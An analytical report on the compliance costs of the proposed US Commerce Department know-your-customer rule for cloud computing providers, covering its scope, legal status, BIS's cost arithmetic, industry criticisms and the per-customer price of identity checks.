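# Compliance costs of know-your-customer rules for cloud computing providers

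## The proposed US rule and whom it covers

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A customer opens an account on a provider's website, enters payment details, and within minutes can run programs on machines in the provider's data center. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers, but many smaller hosting companies offer similar services. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out processing, storage or networks, and the customer decides what software to run on them. Web-based email also runs in the cloud, but the provider chooses the software.

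Foreign hackers have rented American servers to steal data and to spy, then moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and tell the government when a foreigner uses their machines to train certain large AI models. The proposal is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, meaning a legal duty to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Its cost would depend first on what it requires and whom it covers. Industry and the department disagree about the amount, and the official estimate ranges from about $0.3 million to $172 million a year.

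The proposed rule is modeled on one for banks, which since 2003 have had to run a customer identification program (CIP) in the US, a written set of procedures for collecting customers' identities, verifying them and storing the results. A bank first identifies a new customer by asking for a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It then verifies the answers against documents or outside data until it can form a reasonable belief that it knows who the person is. Verification usually takes more work than collecting the details.

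The cloud proposal borrows the bank rule's terms, including the "reasonable belief" test. BIS noted in a press release that other industries already have similar requirements, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. In June 2026, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau and the bank regulators proposed extending CIP requirements to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value (regalert.today, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

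### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. It also let the Secretary exempt providers with good security practices, and restrict or ban accounts that foreign hackers use. The Commerce Department asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21.

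President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, dealt with AI in general but added two duties for cloud providers. They would have to report when a foreign person trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers also verified customers. A foreign reseller is a non-US person that buys IaaS from a provider and resells it.

The department addressed both orders in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and accepted comments until April 29, 2024.

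### Who is a provider and who is foreign

BIS defined an IaaS product broadly, as any service, including free trials, that supplies fundamental computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition covers virtual private servers, where many customers share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. In the preamble, BIS also counts content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, since customers of a name-resolution service do not normally run any software on it. Firms at the edge of the market would have reason to ask whether the rule covers them. The rule does not cover companies that only register domain names.

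A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product, regardless of size. BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it because it believed attackers could use them to reach the wider network. US resellers also count as providers, though a firm that only resells may, by agreement, adopt the CIP of the provider it buys from. BIS agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries of US providers after several early commenters argued that covering them would exceed the executive order.

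A customer is a "US person" if it is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States. A Brazilian student in Boston and an American living in Lisbon are both US persons. The rule also covers a corporate customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. A Delaware company with a German majority shareholder is a US customer with a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider would have to verify that owner. BIS did not settle what "substantial control" means and asked for comments on it.

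### One account, from application to closure

Suppose a small design studio in Lisbon applies to rent a server from a hosting company in Texas. A Portuguese founder owns 80 percent of it, and a silent partner owns the rest.

The host first collects every name under which the studio operates, its principal place of business, the country under whose law it exists, and the locations from which it will use the server. It also needs the names of the beneficial owners, the means and source of payment (a card number, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet), an email address, a telephone number and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the studio reaches the account. The founder has to supply the same kinds of details. The silent partner, who falls below the 25 percent line, does not have to unless he exercises substantial control some other way. Unlike the bank rule, the proposal leaves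 out national identification numbers, because the Bureau concluded from public comments that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

It is less clear how much information an ordinary American applicant would have to provide. In the preamble, BIS says providers would collect the whole list from every applicant. But §7.302 of the regulatory text requires the whole list only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and lets each provider decide what to ask everyone else to determine whether they are US persons. The difference is large for a host with mostly domestic customers. Even under the narrower version, though, the host would have to ask every applicant for some information to find out who is foreign.

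The Texas host next sorts its customers into US and foreign persons. It cannot rely on a ticked box alone and must use reasonable due diligence to check any claim to be a US person. If the customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons, the host has no more to do for that account unless a foreign owner joins later or the customer resells part of the service to a foreigner. The Lisbon studio goes on to verification.

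The host may verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods, or both, so long as its procedures suit its own risks and let it form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. BIS did not prescribe a particular document or database. If the usual methods fail for a company, or leave the host in doubt, the CIP must provide for getting more information about the individuals behind the company, including those who sign for the account.

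The proposal is unclear about whether customers may use an account before verification is complete. Section 7.302 requires providers to verify a foreign customer before opening the account, but it also requires them to set terms for using an account while verification is pending, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Bureau asked for comments on whether to allow early access at all. The answer matters a good deal to providers because their customers expect a server within minutes.

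A provider's customer identification program (CIP) must state when the provider will refuse to open an account for a customer it cannot verify, when it will close such a customer's existing account, and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can correct the problem. Customers must tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider must periodically recheck its information.

Finally, the host would have to keep the details it collected, a copy or description of any document it relied on, a note of other checks and their results, and an account of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or is last accessed; banks keep customers' identifying details for five years after closure. The host would enter most of this information once, but it would have to log IP addresses with the date and time of each access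 or administrative action, so the log would grow for as long as the customer uses the account. The host would also have to protect the records, by encryption or other means, from outsiders and from employees who don't need to see them.

### Duties to the government, resellers and AI training

Each provider would also file a certification form with the department, describing the tools it uses to verify customers and detect malicious activity, the number of its customers, the number of staff who work on IaaS, and all its foreign resellers. The provider would also report how many foreign customers' accounts remain unverified, with the date it opened each one, a timeline for verifying the holder, and a date for shutting off service if verification fails. Every year it would certify that it had reviewed the CIP and updated it for new services and new threats. A new provider would have to file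 before serving its first foreign customer. Any provider would have ten calendar days to hand over its written CIP on request, and the department could carry out its own compliance assessments or ask for an audit.

The proposed rule would also make US providers responsible for their foreign resellers, because BIS has no easy way to regulate a hosting company in another country that rents servers from an American firm and resells them. The US provider would have to make sure that each foreign reseller runs its own CIP, collect the reseller's certification, and submit it yearly. If there is evidence that a reseller has no working CIP or is not making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. If it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. A provider with many small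 resellers abroad would in effect supervise them on the department's behalf.

Transactions, rather than accounts, trigger the duty to report AI training. A provider would have 15 calendar days to report once it knew that a transaction with a foreign person might lead to the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities or automating scams that trick people into giving up access. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of computing operations in the training run, give its start and end dates, and describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would report to their US provider, which would pass the report on. BIS left the technical threshold for a later interpretive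 rule, so the proposal does not specify how large a training run must be to require a report.

The proposal also sets out how the Secretary could restrict accounts under Executive Order 13984. After an investigation, the Secretary could ban or put conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country where many people sell or use American IaaS for attacks. Such an order would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply.

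### Exemption and penalties

A provider could avoid most of these requirements if it set up what BIS calls an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program and the Secretary, at the provider's request, found that the program meets best security practice. The provider would monitor what accounts do instead of verifying who holds them. It would list "red flags" (suspicious identity details, odd account activity, warnings from the police or from victims), look for them, respond when they appear, and keep the list current. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program and stay involved in running it.

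The Secretary would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. Cooperating with criminal investigations and belonging to a consortium for sharing data about abuse would each count in the provider's favor.

A successful applicant would no longer need a CIP or the yearly CIP certification. It would still have to report AI training runs and send the department an annual notice about its program. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time. The proposed rule sets no deadline for deciding on applications, which makes it hard for providers to plan for an exemption.

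The penalties are those of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Violations would include failing to maintain a CIP, missing a certification, making a false statement to the department and continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that has no CIP.

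### Legal status in December 2026

These duties are not yet binding. As of December 2026, there was no known final rule or withdrawal notice for the proposal (RIN 0694-AJ35, docket DOC-2021-0007).

The department's regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of rules in preparation, gives little indication of the proposal's status. The proposal was still on the fall 2024 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). It is missing from the spring 2025 highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), and a law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. All of these are selections for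 trade specialists, so a missing entry is weak evidence. The proposal is probably dormant, neither finished nor formally withdrawn. An agenda entry on "cloud computing products and services" belongs to a separate project about cloud services from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, according to *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, but Executive Order 13984 remains in force. It rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and President Trump continued for another year in March 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks only Executive Order 14110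 as revoked.

The proposal therefore lost part of its legal basis. BIS had based the AI training reports and the duty to police foreign resellers on Executive Order 14110, whose instruction to write those parts is no longer in force. The core requirement, that providers verify their own foreign customers, rests on Executive Order 13984 and is unaffected. That order may also give some support to the reseller duty, because it refers to verifying any foreign "sub-lessee" of a US provider's products, which could describe a reseller's customer.

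The department could therefore still finalize the customer checks, although Executive Order 13984 directed it only to propose them, which it did in 2024. Meanwhile, it has also addressed foreign use of American computing power through an export rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS expected to give providers up to a year to comply with the customer checks after publishing a final rule.

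## The Commerce Department's cost estimate

A US agency that proposes a significant rule has to publish a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits. In its analysis, published with the proposed rule, BIS estimated a cost of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, mostly because the number of firms the rule would cover is uncertain. A hosting company could learn little from the range about its own costs, but the arithmetic behind it is simple, and anyone can rerun it with different numbers.

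### Seven tasks, priced by the hour

BIS divided compliance into seven tasks. For six of them it multiplied the number of firms by the share it expected to do the task, the hours each firm would need, and an hourly wage. The cost of checking customers also depends on how many accounts a firm opens, so there BIS multiplied by the number of new accounts and a cost per account. The whole estimate comes down to this:

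*Annual cost = (firms × share affected × hours × wage, added up over six tasks) + (firms × share affected × new accounts per firm × cost per account)*

BIS took the mean wages of operations managers and lawyers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and doubled them to cover benefits and overhead. This gave $118 an hour for a manager and $157 for a lawyer. BIS allowed a manager about 20 minutes to check one customer, which comes to $39, an estimate that industry disputes.

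For example, in the high case for the yearly certification, a manager spends 24 hours on it ($2,832) and a lawyer spends five ($785). This costs each firm $3,617, or $6.6 million across all 1,837 firms.

Three of the tasks happen only once: reading the rule, writing the CIP, and teaching foreign resellers what they have to do. BIS spread these costs over ten years, as if each firm had borrowed the money and repaid it in equal yearly installments, using interest rates (called discount rates) of 7 percent and 3 percent. Writing a CIP costs $9,440, or $1,256 a year at 7 percent and $1,074 a year at 3 percent.

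At 7 percent, the estimate looks like this:

| Task | Work per firm | Low total | High total | Share of high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $397,308 | 0.2% |
| Writing the CIP | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 | 1.3% |
| Checking customers | 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, 20 minutes each | $77,880 | $71,532,780 | 41.7% |
| Updating the CIP | From 36 hours once a year to 104 hours three times a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 | 42.4% |
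| Certifying every year | 13 to 29 hours a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 | 3.9% |
| Educating foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 | 1.7% |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | 28 to 80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 | 8.8% |
| **Total** | | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** | |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the low and high totals are $270,672 and $170,901,923. The published range takes its low figure from the 3 percent calculation and its high figure from the 7 percent calculation. This inconsistency has little effect because the discount rate applies only to the one-time tasks, which make up about 3 percent of the high total.

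The shares are BIS's own guesses. In the low case, it expected 20 of 25 firms (80 percent) to write a CIP, believing that the others already have something equivalent. In the high case, it expected all 1,837 firms to write one. Oddly, in both cases more firms write a CIP than read the rule (20 against 13, and 1,837 against 1,653), but reading the rule costs so little that correcting this would barely change the total.

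BIS had even less information about foreign resellers, because providers treat their reseller lists as confidential. It assumed that about half of US providers have at least one foreign reseller, with bounds of 25 and 75 percent. It then allotted each of these providers 130 hours of teaching, regardless of how many resellers it has. The estimate excludes the resellers' own costs because they fall on foreign companies.

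### What drives the total

At the same discount rate, the high estimate of total cost is about 620 times the low one. The number of active firms rises from 20 to 1,837, a factor of 92, while the cost per firm rises from about $13,800 to about $93,500, a factor of less than seven. The number of firms varies more, so narrowing the range should start with a better count of firms.

Two tasks account for 84 percent of the high figure for a single firm. Checking 1,000 new customers costs $38,940, and updating the CIP three times costs $39,624.

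In its high case, BIS estimated that updating a CIP costs more than writing one, so it seems to have either overestimated the cost of updating or underestimated the cost of writing. It allowed 80 hours of a manager's time and no lawyer's time to write a CIP, for a cost of $9,440. For each update, it allowed the same 80 hours plus 24 hours of a lawyer's time, for a cost of $13,208. BIS also added two updates a year to the one that the proposed rule requires, to cover major changes in a firm's business or in the threats it faces. Without those two, the high total falls by about $49 million, to $123 million.

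The assumed number of accounts is a bigger problem. In its low case, BIS assumes that 20 firms each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 nationwide. BIS describes these firms as the core group of American providers, and says elsewhere in the proposal that four large companies dominate the market. If the core group includes those four, each of the world's largest cloud companies would sign up about two foreign customers a week in the low case. BIS gave no source for the figure.

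In its high case, BIS assumed that 1,837 firms would each check 1,000 new accounts a year, or about 1.8 million in total. That national total is easier to believe, but BIS spread it evenly over firms that are nearly all small. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registries, objected that BIS had offered no support for either number. It also pointed out that 1,000 checks would take a firm 330 hours a year, which is less than an hour a day.

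Both cases count only new accounts, although providers would also have to verify their existing foreign customers. At BIS's cost per customer, a host with 5,000 foreign customers when the rule took effect would spend about $195,000 verifying them, five times the yearly cost of checking customers in the high case. The estimate omits this cost and the costs of software, identity-checking vendors and secure storage, though one of the coalition's members put the cost of setting up a CIP at a smaller company at more than $1 million.

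BIS never gave a central estimate in dollars. The closest equivalent is its separate estimate of paperwork hours, required by federal law, which mostly used the midpoints between its low and high cases. BIS estimated that 929 firms would spend about 84,000 hours a year on updates and certifications, assuming one update per firm instead of three. The same part of the proposal puts the government's cost of reviewing the filings at $409,200, based on 500 notifications that would each take two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour. But those inputs give a total of $1,023,000, and the published figure matches 200 notifications. If all 1,837 firms filed, the reviews would cost about $3.8 million.

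### How many firms

For the low case, BIS studied the industry's supply chain, identified about 25 providers, and assumed that no American company resells their services. For the high case, it added every telecommunications reseller in the United States, 1,812 firms in the Census Bureau's 2020 figures. BIS conceded that most of these firms probably do not resell cloud services but said it included them all because any of them might.

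According to BLS, telecommunications resellers buy capacity from the owners of telephone and data networks and sell wired and wireless service to households and businesses. The category includes mobile phone brands that have no network of their own. These companies are mostly not in the cloud business, though some may rent out servers on the side. BIS had no data on how many do.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a different category, 518210 in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which federal agencies use to classify businesses. This category covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, and the coalition says it included more than 17,000 entities in 2021.

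The category does fit better. HigherGov's *Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services*, a reference page for government contractors, lists cloud computing and web hosting in its description of the category. But the category also includes firms that process or enter data for clients, which do not rent out servers. Vertical IQ's *Data Processing & Hosting*, a market research profile, lists Automatic Data Processing, known for payroll, and Fiserv, known for payments, among the industry's large companies, along with the hosting company Rackspace.

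The coalition's 17,000 may also be a count of locations, whereas BIS counted each firm once, however many offices it had. Vertical IQ puts the number of companies in the industry at about 11,500 and reports that only half of them operate from a single location, so 17,000 is plausible as a number of sites but looks too high as a number of firms. The category may also leave out companies that sell server space but whose main business lies elsewhere, such as telephone carriers and IT consultancies. Still, the coalition's figure is best read as a ceiling on the number of specialist firms, and the number that rent out servers could be far below 11,500.

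### Which services count

Part of the disagreement about firms is over the definition of IaaS. The regulatory text covers services on which a customer can run "software that is not predefined," but BIS did not define "predefined." Many early commenters wanted the broadest possible reading to catch more hackers, while others wanted BIS to exclude cloud services that do not amount to renting a computer. BIS chose what it called an expansive definition.

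The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the three services BIS added in the preamble (content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution) do not fit the regulatory text. A customer of a content delivery network chooses which files the network copies but cannot run an operating system on it. "Proxy services" might include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic and pass it through another server, but a VPN user typically chooses little more than the server's location. The coalition also saw no reason to cover domain name resolution while leaving out domain name registration, because the two work together to get a visitor to a website. The coalition has the stronger argument on all three services, and BIS would have to change either the preamble or the regulatory text.

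The coalition also warned that the rule might reach blogging platforms and family photo storage. It noted that the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, had already urged BIS to treat web hosting and domain registration as IaaS. This fear seems overdrawn, because the regulatory text describes a customer who controls the operating system, storage and applications, and a blogger controls none of these. But one sentence in the preamble supports the fear. BIS wrote that the definition includes every service for which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware that the customer does not control, which is true of nearly everything sold over the internet.

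BSA, a software industry association, asked BIS to explicitly exclude platform as a service and software as a service from the definition. The definition already seems to exclude software as a service, such as web-based email, because customers use a finished program. A company that sells platform as a service could read the definition either way, because it runs the operating system but its customers upload and run programs that it did not choose.

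Thousands of companies rent servers and build other services on them, such as a site where job seekers upload résumés. The coalition also feared that such a company might count as a reseller, and asked BIS to limit the term to firms that buy IaaS products to resell them as they are. The text is clearer on this point than the coalition allowed. It defines a reseller as a person with a reseller account, and a reseller account as one for offering "those products", meaning IaaS products, to someone else. A résumé site does not offer its users servers, so it does not seem to fit this definition.

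These distinctions affect the cost even where a court would eventually rule for industry. Because the penalties are high, a firm that is unsure whether the definition covers it may comply anyway, and would then spend as much as a firm that is clearly covered.

A broad definition would also multiply the number of accounts. The coalition cited nearly 200 million live websites and "billions" of VPN users, though the article it linked for VPNs puts the number at 1.6 billion. Both are worldwide totals of existing sites and users, so neither is close to an estimate of new foreign accounts with American providers. Many of the sites and users have no connection to an American provider, and one hosting account can run dozens of websites. Still, the totals show how much the cost depends on the definition. If it covered VPNs and American providers gained ten million new foreign subscribers a year, the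 cost at $39 each would be $390 million, more than twice BIS's high estimate for all seven tasks.

### Finding the foreign customers

BIS estimated only the cost of checking foreign customers. Several commenters replied that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without checking everyone. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that if Americans do not have to prove anything, a foreign hacker only has to claim to be American. The people the government most wants to find are the most likely to lie, so a rule that relies on what applicants say would identify only the foreigners who answer truthfully.

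The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, examined how American customers could prove they are not foreign. It compared the problem to the checks that employers make on new hires and concluded that only a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate would do. A driver's license would not be enough, because foreigners in the United States can get one too. Providers would in effect have to ask their American customers for passports, and many would keep copies in case of an audit.

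This overstates what the proposed rule requires. CDT described a US person as a citizen or a green card holder, but under the proposed definition anyone located in the United States is also a US person. An Ohio license is fairly good evidence that the holder lives in Ohio, even though it doesn't prove citizenship. That would usually be enough, because the proposal calls for "reasonable due diligence" rather than certainty. So would cheaper evidence that many providers already have, such as a billing address, a telephone number or the location of an internet connection.

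A hacker can fake the evidence that costs least to check. A stolen American credit card and a rented connection in Ohio would satisfy most automated checks. A provider would have to decide how much doubt is reasonable. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS had given no standard for deciding this and no safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect a firm from penalties if it followed them. BIS was itself unsure whether the information it proposed to collect would let providers tell foreign customers from others, and asked the public for comment on this.

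The cost depends heavily on how much work it takes to confirm that a customer is American. Suppose a host signs up 10,000 customers a year, of whom 1,000 are foreign. In BIS's high case, checking the foreign customers costs the host $38,940. If the host had to run the same 20-minute check on everybody, it would pay ten times as much, and the high total for 1,837 such firms would rise from $172 million to about $816 million. If confirming that a customer is American took two minutes, the 9,000 Americans would add about $35,000 per firm, nearly doubling the cost of checking customers. BIS's approach of pricing foreign accounts alone works only if software can identify the Americans at almost no cost.

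### Rerunning the estimate

At the high case's cost of about $93,500 per firm, the coalition's count of 17,000 firms gives a total of about $1.6 billion a year, more than nine times the official maximum. Vertical IQ's count of 11,500 gives about $1.1 billion. Applying the low case's modest assumptions about hours and accounts to 17,000 firms instead of 25 gives about $188 million, so the choice of business category alone can push the total above BIS's range.

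The $1.6 billion estimate is probably too high, partly because the category includes payroll companies and may count locations rather than firms. The high case also assumes that every firm would revise its CIP three times a year and open 1,000 new foreign accounts, and that three in four would deal with foreign resellers. A regional web host with a few dozen customers abroad would do much less. BIS assumed that every firm would write its own CIP, although American resellers could adopt a supplier's program and any provider could apply for an exemption. Both options should lower the cost, but nobody has estimated by how much.

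The official range, by contrast, understates costs for the largest providers, because neither its low nor its high estimate assumes that any firm checks more than 1,000 accounts. If one provider gained a million new foreign accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million, about 140 times BIS's low estimate for the entire country. The million accounts are illustrative, since neither the proposal nor the comments on it give foreign sign-ups for the big cloud companies, but the number is plausible for a company that sells worldwide and offers free trials, which the rule also covers.

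This figure may also overstate the cost. At 20 minutes per account, the provider would need about 160 full-time staff to do the checks. A company of that size would instead buy or build software that settles most cases in seconds and keep its staff for the doubtful ones. The average cost per check would then fall well below $39, perhaps after a large initial expense. A provider might also reduce the number of checks by ending free trials for foreigners or, if the final rule allowed it, by asking for identification only when a trial customer starts to pay.

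A more realistic model of the market would have a few large providers with most of the accounts and many small firms with few. If each of the four dominant providers checked a million new foreign accounts at $39 each, and 1,833 other firms each paid the $13,800 of the low case, the total would be about $181 million a year. That is close to BIS's maximum, but the cost is divided differently among firms. In BIS's high case, a typical small firm and the country's largest provider each pay $93,500. In the mixed case, the four dominant providers pay about 86 percent of the total, nearly all of it for checking customers, and the price of one check affects the total more than any other number in the formula.

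### Revenue and benefits

The totals look small beside the industry's sales. Vertical IQ puts the yearly revenue of data processing and hosting companies at $395 billion. BIS's high estimate is about 0.04 percent of that, and the rerun's $1.6 billion is about 0.4 percent. FRED's *Total Revenue for Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* (2024), which republishes Census Bureau data, puts revenue at $311 billion in 2022, up from $184 billion in 2018. The two estimates are about 0.06 and 0.5 percent of the 2022 figure.

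Both series include payroll and payment processing as well as cloud services, which makes the percentages too low. A fairer comparison would use only revenue from foreign customers, since that is the business the rule would burden. If foreigners accounted for a tenth of the industry's revenue, $1.6 billion would be about 4 percent of that foreign revenue, enough to affect prices. Averages also hide differences in size. $93,500 is less than 0.3 percent of the $34 million that Vertical IQ's average company takes in each year, but it would be more than 9 percent of revenue for a host that takes in $1 million.

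BIS put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. It argued that attackers using rented servers can steal trade secrets and health records, disrupt critical industries and force companies to pay ransoms, and that the costs of such attacks are "undoubtedly high." But it said that it could not calculate the number of attacks with certainty and lacked the data to compare benefits with costs. It also did not estimate what share of attacks identity checks would prevent, which would be needed to calculate the benefits even if total losses were known. For its benefits to equal its costs, the rule would have to prevent about $277,000 of harm a year in the low case and $172 million in the high case.

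Critics cited this gap as a reason not to proceed with the rule. ITIF wrote that the trade-off made no sense on the evidence the government had made public. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a rule with unmeasured benefits and understated costs would be "arbitrary and capricious," which is a legal ground for a court to strike down an agency's rule. It cited a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which had concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. However, the committee's evidence was also thin. It reported that it had not been briefed on any rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones.

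## What it costs to verify one customer

The Department of Commerce estimates that, on average, a check takes 20 minutes and costs $39, across customers ranging from a student renting a single server to a multinational company with owners in several countries. The 20 minutes include collecting the customer's details, verifying them and recording the results. The department gave no source for the figure.

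The cost varies widely between customers. Software can approve many individuals in seconds, but an employee may have to review those it rejects or cannot verify. Companies take longest because the provider must also identify and check their owners.

### Individuals approved by software

An automated check usually has three steps, which the crowdfunding platform Startnext describes in *How does ID verification work with Stripe?* (2026). First, the applicant photographs both sides of an identity document, and software checks whether it is genuine. The applicant then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. Finally, the software checks the name, date of birth and identification number against official data. Many products also test for "liveness," meaning whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photo or a recording.

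Several companies sell such checks and publish their prices. Didit charges $0.33 for a document check, a liveness test, a face match and an analysis of the applicant's device. Veriff's *Plans & Pricing* lists a fully automated check at $0.80, with a minimum of $49 a month and discounts above 5,000 checks a month. *The easiest way to verify identities*, from the payments company Stripe, lists a price of $1.50 for checking a document and a selfie. These are list prices from the second half of 2026, and they exclude what a provider spends on connecting the check to its sign-up page. Veriff says its software takes six seconds on average to reach a decision once the applicant has finished.

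BIS's figure of $39 is 26 times Stripe's fee and more than 100 times Didit's, so it is far too high for a customer approved by software. But the cost per paying customer is somewhat higher than the list price, because the provider also pays for checks on people who fail or never buy anything. Stripe advises its clients in *Before going live* to limit how often one person can attempt a check, because fraudsters could otherwise run up the bill.

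Database checks are also weaker for foreign applicants. Stripe sells a number lookup for $0.50, but only for US Social Security numbers, and the proposed rule would not require providers to collect national identification numbers. For many foreign applicants, verification would depend mainly on the identity document and a face match.

Official estimates for banks also suggest that checking an individual takes little time. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) allows two minutes per new account to obtain and verify a customer's identity, keep the record and check government lists of suspected terrorists. The figure comes from *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2024), which also allows each institution 11 hours a year to update its program and notify customers. At BIS's hourly wage, two minutes cost about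 $4. FinCEN counts only the paperwork that its rule adds, which explains part of the gap between its two minutes and BIS's 20. Still, banks have run these programs for two decades, and BIS did not explain why a hosting company would need ten times as long.

### Individuals who need manual review

Automated checks reject many honest people. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, recruited 3,991 people to try five commercial identity verification products. They photographed their identity cards and faces on their own, as real customers would. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) found that four of the products rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. These errors could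 come from any step, from a blurry photo to the face match.

The participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better photo. Real applicants could retry, and Veriff does not charge for retries, so fewer should need an employee's help. But the participants used American identity cards, while a cloud provider would have to handle many kinds of foreign documents. One product also rejected Black participants and people with darker skin unusually often. A provider that used it and had many customers in Africa could expect more manual work than the average suggests.

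The Department of Homeland Security found even larger differences when it tested seven document checkers in 2025, using fakes and genuine identity cards from Maryland and California. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the systems rejected anywhere from 0.6 percent to more than 97 percent of genuine documents. The system with the 0.6 percent rate accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. Only one of the seven met the department's minimum standards for both kinds of error. A provider that chooses a product for its low rejection rate may therefore spend less on manual reviews but let in more impostors.

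The face match worked better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met the minimum standards in that part of the test. But an honest applicant has to pass every step, so the errors add up. In an earlier round, the department tried more than 3,000 combinations of systems, and only 5 percent of them correctly verified at least 90 percent of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

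None of these tests measured how many cases a company passes to its staff. The rate at which software rejects genuine users is a reasonable substitute, and about 10 percent seems a fair planning figure for a good product. Suspicious applicants would raise that figure.

Someone then has to look at the images, perhaps ask for another document, make a decision and record how they resolved any discrepancy. Twenty minutes is plausible for this work, so BIS's estimate fits manual review much better than an automated check. BIS's wage of $118 an hour is more doubtful. In a notice of the same name about company owners, FinCEN (2024) used $48.95, the median pay of a compliance officer plus benefits. At that rate, 20 minutes would cost about $16.

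A provider can also pay the seller to review doubtful cases. Veriff's next plan up costs $1.39 per check, $0.59 more than the automated plan, and includes trained staff who examine cases the software cannot decide. If one applicant in ten needs human review, the extra charge comes to about $6 per review, though part of that charge covers other features, such as video recording. Didit offers an automated agent that investigates doubtful cases for $0.20 each.

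The cost of manual review matters most for small accounts. If a server rents for $5 a month, a $39 review costs almost eight months of revenue, so the provider has good reason to turn the applicant away instead of doing the review.

### Companies and their owners

To verify a foreign company under the proposed rule, a provider would first establish that the company exists, then identify its beneficial owners and verify each one who is foreign. Verifying an owner costs no more than verifying any other individual, but identifying the owners takes up most of the time.

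FinCEN estimates that the equivalent bank rule takes 80 minutes per company account, which costs $65 at the hourly wage FinCEN uses and $157 at the one BIS uses. This estimate is based on little evidence. An advocacy group whose members include many banks, responding to a FinCEN notice of December 2019, estimated that the work takes 40 to 120 minutes, and FinCEN took the midpoint. The American Bankers Association (2024) says even this range is too low, citing a poll of its members. FinCEN estimates the total cost at $373 million a year for about 15,200 financial institutions, more than twice BIS's high estimate for the entire cloud rule.

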